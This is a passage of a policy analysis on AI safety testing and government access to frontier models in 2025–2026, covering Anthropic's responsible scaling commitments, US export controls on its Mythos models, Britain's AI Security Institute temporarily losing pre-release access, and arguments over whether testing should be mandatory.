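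He was answering a question about the "race to the top", a favourite phrase of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Companies racing to release products have a reason to cut corners on safety, but the hope is that they will also compete to look responsible. When one company publishes a safety practice, its rivals find it awkward to explain to customers, staff and governments why they have not. In Sellitto's version, Anthropic builds a prototype, tests it and releases it to "create public knowledge". His evidence was that Anthropic had published the first responsible scaling policy in 2023, that other companies had followed, and that 16 had then made a common promise at the Seoul summit. This sequence fits his theory, but the governments behind the summit also wanted such promises, so Anthropic's example was probably only part of the cause.

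### The forecasts about Washington

Trump repealed Biden's order on 20 January 2025, ending its requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. But the US institute, renamed CAISI, and its agreement with Anthropic both survived. In written answers to a House committee that September (*Testimony of Jack Clark*), Clark (2025) described the 2024 memorandum as an agreement with CAISI and credited it with helping the government understand what AI models could do in areas of national security.

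Sellitto's expectation of continuity held up well at first for testing, but for government use of Anthropic's AI it failed in February 2026, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology. By October the two sides were doing business again. That month, according to Anthropic's news page *Partnerships*, the company agreed to give government customers a 40% discount through the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing.

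The dramatic departure came in June 2026. FedScoop had asked Sellitto about the possible loss of Biden's policies, but what Trump did that month was to tighten the government's grip on new models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives this sequence:

- 2 June: In an executive order, Trump called on AI companies to submit their models voluntarily for safety testing for 30 days before general release. The administration had reportedly planned on 90 days and shortened the period after lobbying.
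- 12 June: The administration used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two new Anthropic models. The ban extended to foreign employees of American companies.
- 13 June: Anthropic suspended both models for all users.
- 26 June: Anthropic said the government had allowed it to release Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and agencies.
- 30 June: The Commerce Department lifted the directive.
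- 1 July: Fable 5 became available to the public worldwide. Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.

The government said it was worried about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic called it a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". To end the controls, the company tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). Trump's order formally left the choice with developers, but Anthropic had a strong reason to cooperate because it had just lost its newest products for more than two weeks.

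Chatham House called the policy volatile and argued that excluding foreigners also excludes allied safety institutes, which weakens the evidence everyone relies on in a shared crisis. A defender of the directive could reply that a government with real doubts about a model's safeguards needs to be able to act quickly, but that would justify a short suspension for all users better than a ban based on nationality, since a jailbreak works equally well for criminals who are American.

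These events strengthen Sellitto's case for a federal baseline. The EU negotiated with Anthropic for weeks over access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. A published American rule on when an allied government may have access to a model would have helped both sides plan. By September the administration had an AI security framework but had declined to publish it. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that prominent organisations on the left and right had jointly asked for the framework's release. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force added a small part of a public baseline when it told developers to report security incidents involving their models.

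### The companies' own promises

Sellitto was right that Anthropic's commitments would outlast Biden's. The company still tests new models against its responsible scaling policy. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

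However, Anthropic also changed the policy in 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for AI that automates AI research and AI that helps develop novel biological and chemical weapons. It also lists changes to redaction and to the governance and review of such reports. A company may have good reason to update a threshold, because models become too capable for existing tests to measure. But Sellitto offered the commitments as protection against a change of government, and they give much less protection if Anthropic itself decides to change them.

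The company also decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November release, that these decisions ultimately rest on impressions. Mowshowitz thinks most of them turn out well but disputes the decision on automated research, noting that METR, the independent evaluator, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

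The signatories at Seoul agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their home governments, but they did not promise early access to any particular government. Anthropic's home government is that of the United States, so the company could refuse Britain early access to a model without breaking its Seoul promises.

### How Britain lost early access and regained it

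Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, together with Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. About a week later the Financial Times reported that UK AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before the launch, although comparable American organisations had. According to the FT, this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute.

A lack of time does not seem to explain it. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days before release, received its scores on 212 benchmarks, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. METR assessed how well the model could do AI research, so its work was no substitute for UK AISI's simulated network attacks.

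Anthropic did not explain the decision. The British government avoided criticising the company, and a Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

A likely reason emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior administration official who said the request was made "because they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

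The official's account is compatible with the British test of GPT-6 Astra if American testers saw that model first. It also fits the launch announcement, in which Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and promised to work with the government on wider access. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request. But nobody has published the date of the request, so Anthropic may have held Mythos 5.1 back before anyone asked.

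The dispute soon reached other models. On 22 September Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described Anthropic's release as the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model to the institute.

The White House then backed down. The Straits Times published a Reuters account of the reversal, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), after the Telegraph first reported it on 11 October. The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute would keep its early access. Narayan was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, but when Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".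 Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) put the interruption at 17 days in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, based on the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted about 40 days if counted from the release of Mythos 5.1.

In September The Next Web proposed judging whether this was an exception or a new policy by whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release. Opus 5.5 came out while the White House request was in force, so the first fair test was Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. According to Mowshowitz's review, its system card has a section on testing by UK AISI, which suggests that the institute had the model before launch and that early access has returned.

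Anthropic has continued to make voluntary agreements with other governments. The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1. In October, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore on AI safety and model evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*). Either arrangement could face the same difficulty as Britain's, because Washington can repeat its request.

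Sellitto has made no known public comment on the June measures or the British episode, and there is no evidence that he took part in the decision to withhold Mythos 5.1. By then Anthropic had put Cuéllar in charge of its dealings with governments. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*, discussed that appointment in the context of the company's fights with Washington over the Pentagon and export controls. Sellitto argued in 2024 for giving government institutes access, but we cannot infer from those arguments what he would have advised when his own government asked Anthropic to make an ally wait.

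### Should testing be compulsory?

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, a model sent only to the American testers is examined less thoroughly, which hurts American users as well as British ones. This is a better argument for British access than national pride. It also weakens the White House's security reason, because an agency that wants to know whether a model threatens American systems should want the most capable testers to look at it early.

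Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change was more pessimistic. McBride argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset and may see a British-led network of institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride therefore called any British strategy that relied on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The October reversal counts against the strongest version of this view, but Narayan's caution suggests that the British government takes the risk seriously.

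Ed Newton-Rex objects to the system being voluntary and thinks governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. The main argument for a mandate is that under a voluntary system, a developer can withhold the model that most needs testing, and it may have commercial or political reasons to do so.

A British law would not have solved the problem in this case, though. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British organisations. The law would have more force over a model on general sale, such as Opus 5.5. But compulsory testing works best in the country where the developer is based, because if a British requirement conflicted with an American export control, a developer would probably obey its own government and release the model late in Britain, or not at all.

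In the US, the difficulty is how much to trust the government with the power to block a model. A court found in August 2026 that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism. If officials could also block a model by failing it in a test, they would have another way to punish a company, unless the law required published criteria and a right of appeal. Sellitto's complaint about applications that vanish into a "black box" would apply to these tests too.

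Legal compulsion might also damage the informal cooperation that has made the institutes' best work possible. A law can more easily make a company hand over documents than make it as candid as Anthropic was with the testers in 2025. But bank supervisors have frank private conversations with banks they can punish, so compulsion and candour can coexist.

To make UK AISI less dependent on early access, Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that it also help build up Britain's private testing firms, develop its open-source testing software Inspect, and research ways to verify claims about AI systems. This work would keep the institute useful if access were interrupted again, but it would not replace early access to a dangerous model.

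### What Anthropic has proposed

In his 2025 answers to Congress, Clark asked for a law to authorise CAISI permanently. The executive branch can close an institute it created itself, but closing one established by law would normally take another law. Clark also wanted Congress to fund staff who understood both AI and national security, and to consider ways of giving them more classified computing. Like Sellitto, he reasoned that Anthropic's own national security expertise is "limited relative to the federal government".

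The proposal addresses a fear from late 2024 that a new administration would abolish the institute. That did not happen. Making the institute permanent would not by itself have stopped the White House from asking developers to withhold models from Britain, and it would not require CAISI to publish its findings or developers to submit models.

Amodei went considerably further in November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier developers, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. He also suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. Anthropic had already started on embedding evaluators voluntarily. In September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to place them at Anthropic, with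 an expected investment of at least $1 billion over five years.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape for their own benefit. Anthropic could more easily afford compulsory testing than a new competitor could, and it would no longer be at a disadvantage for volunteering for tests that rivals skip. But the plan targets frontier developers, which already spend enormous sums on training, so the cost of testing is unlikely to keep a newcomer out. The power to block training is a more serious worry, for the same reason as the power to fail a model in a test.
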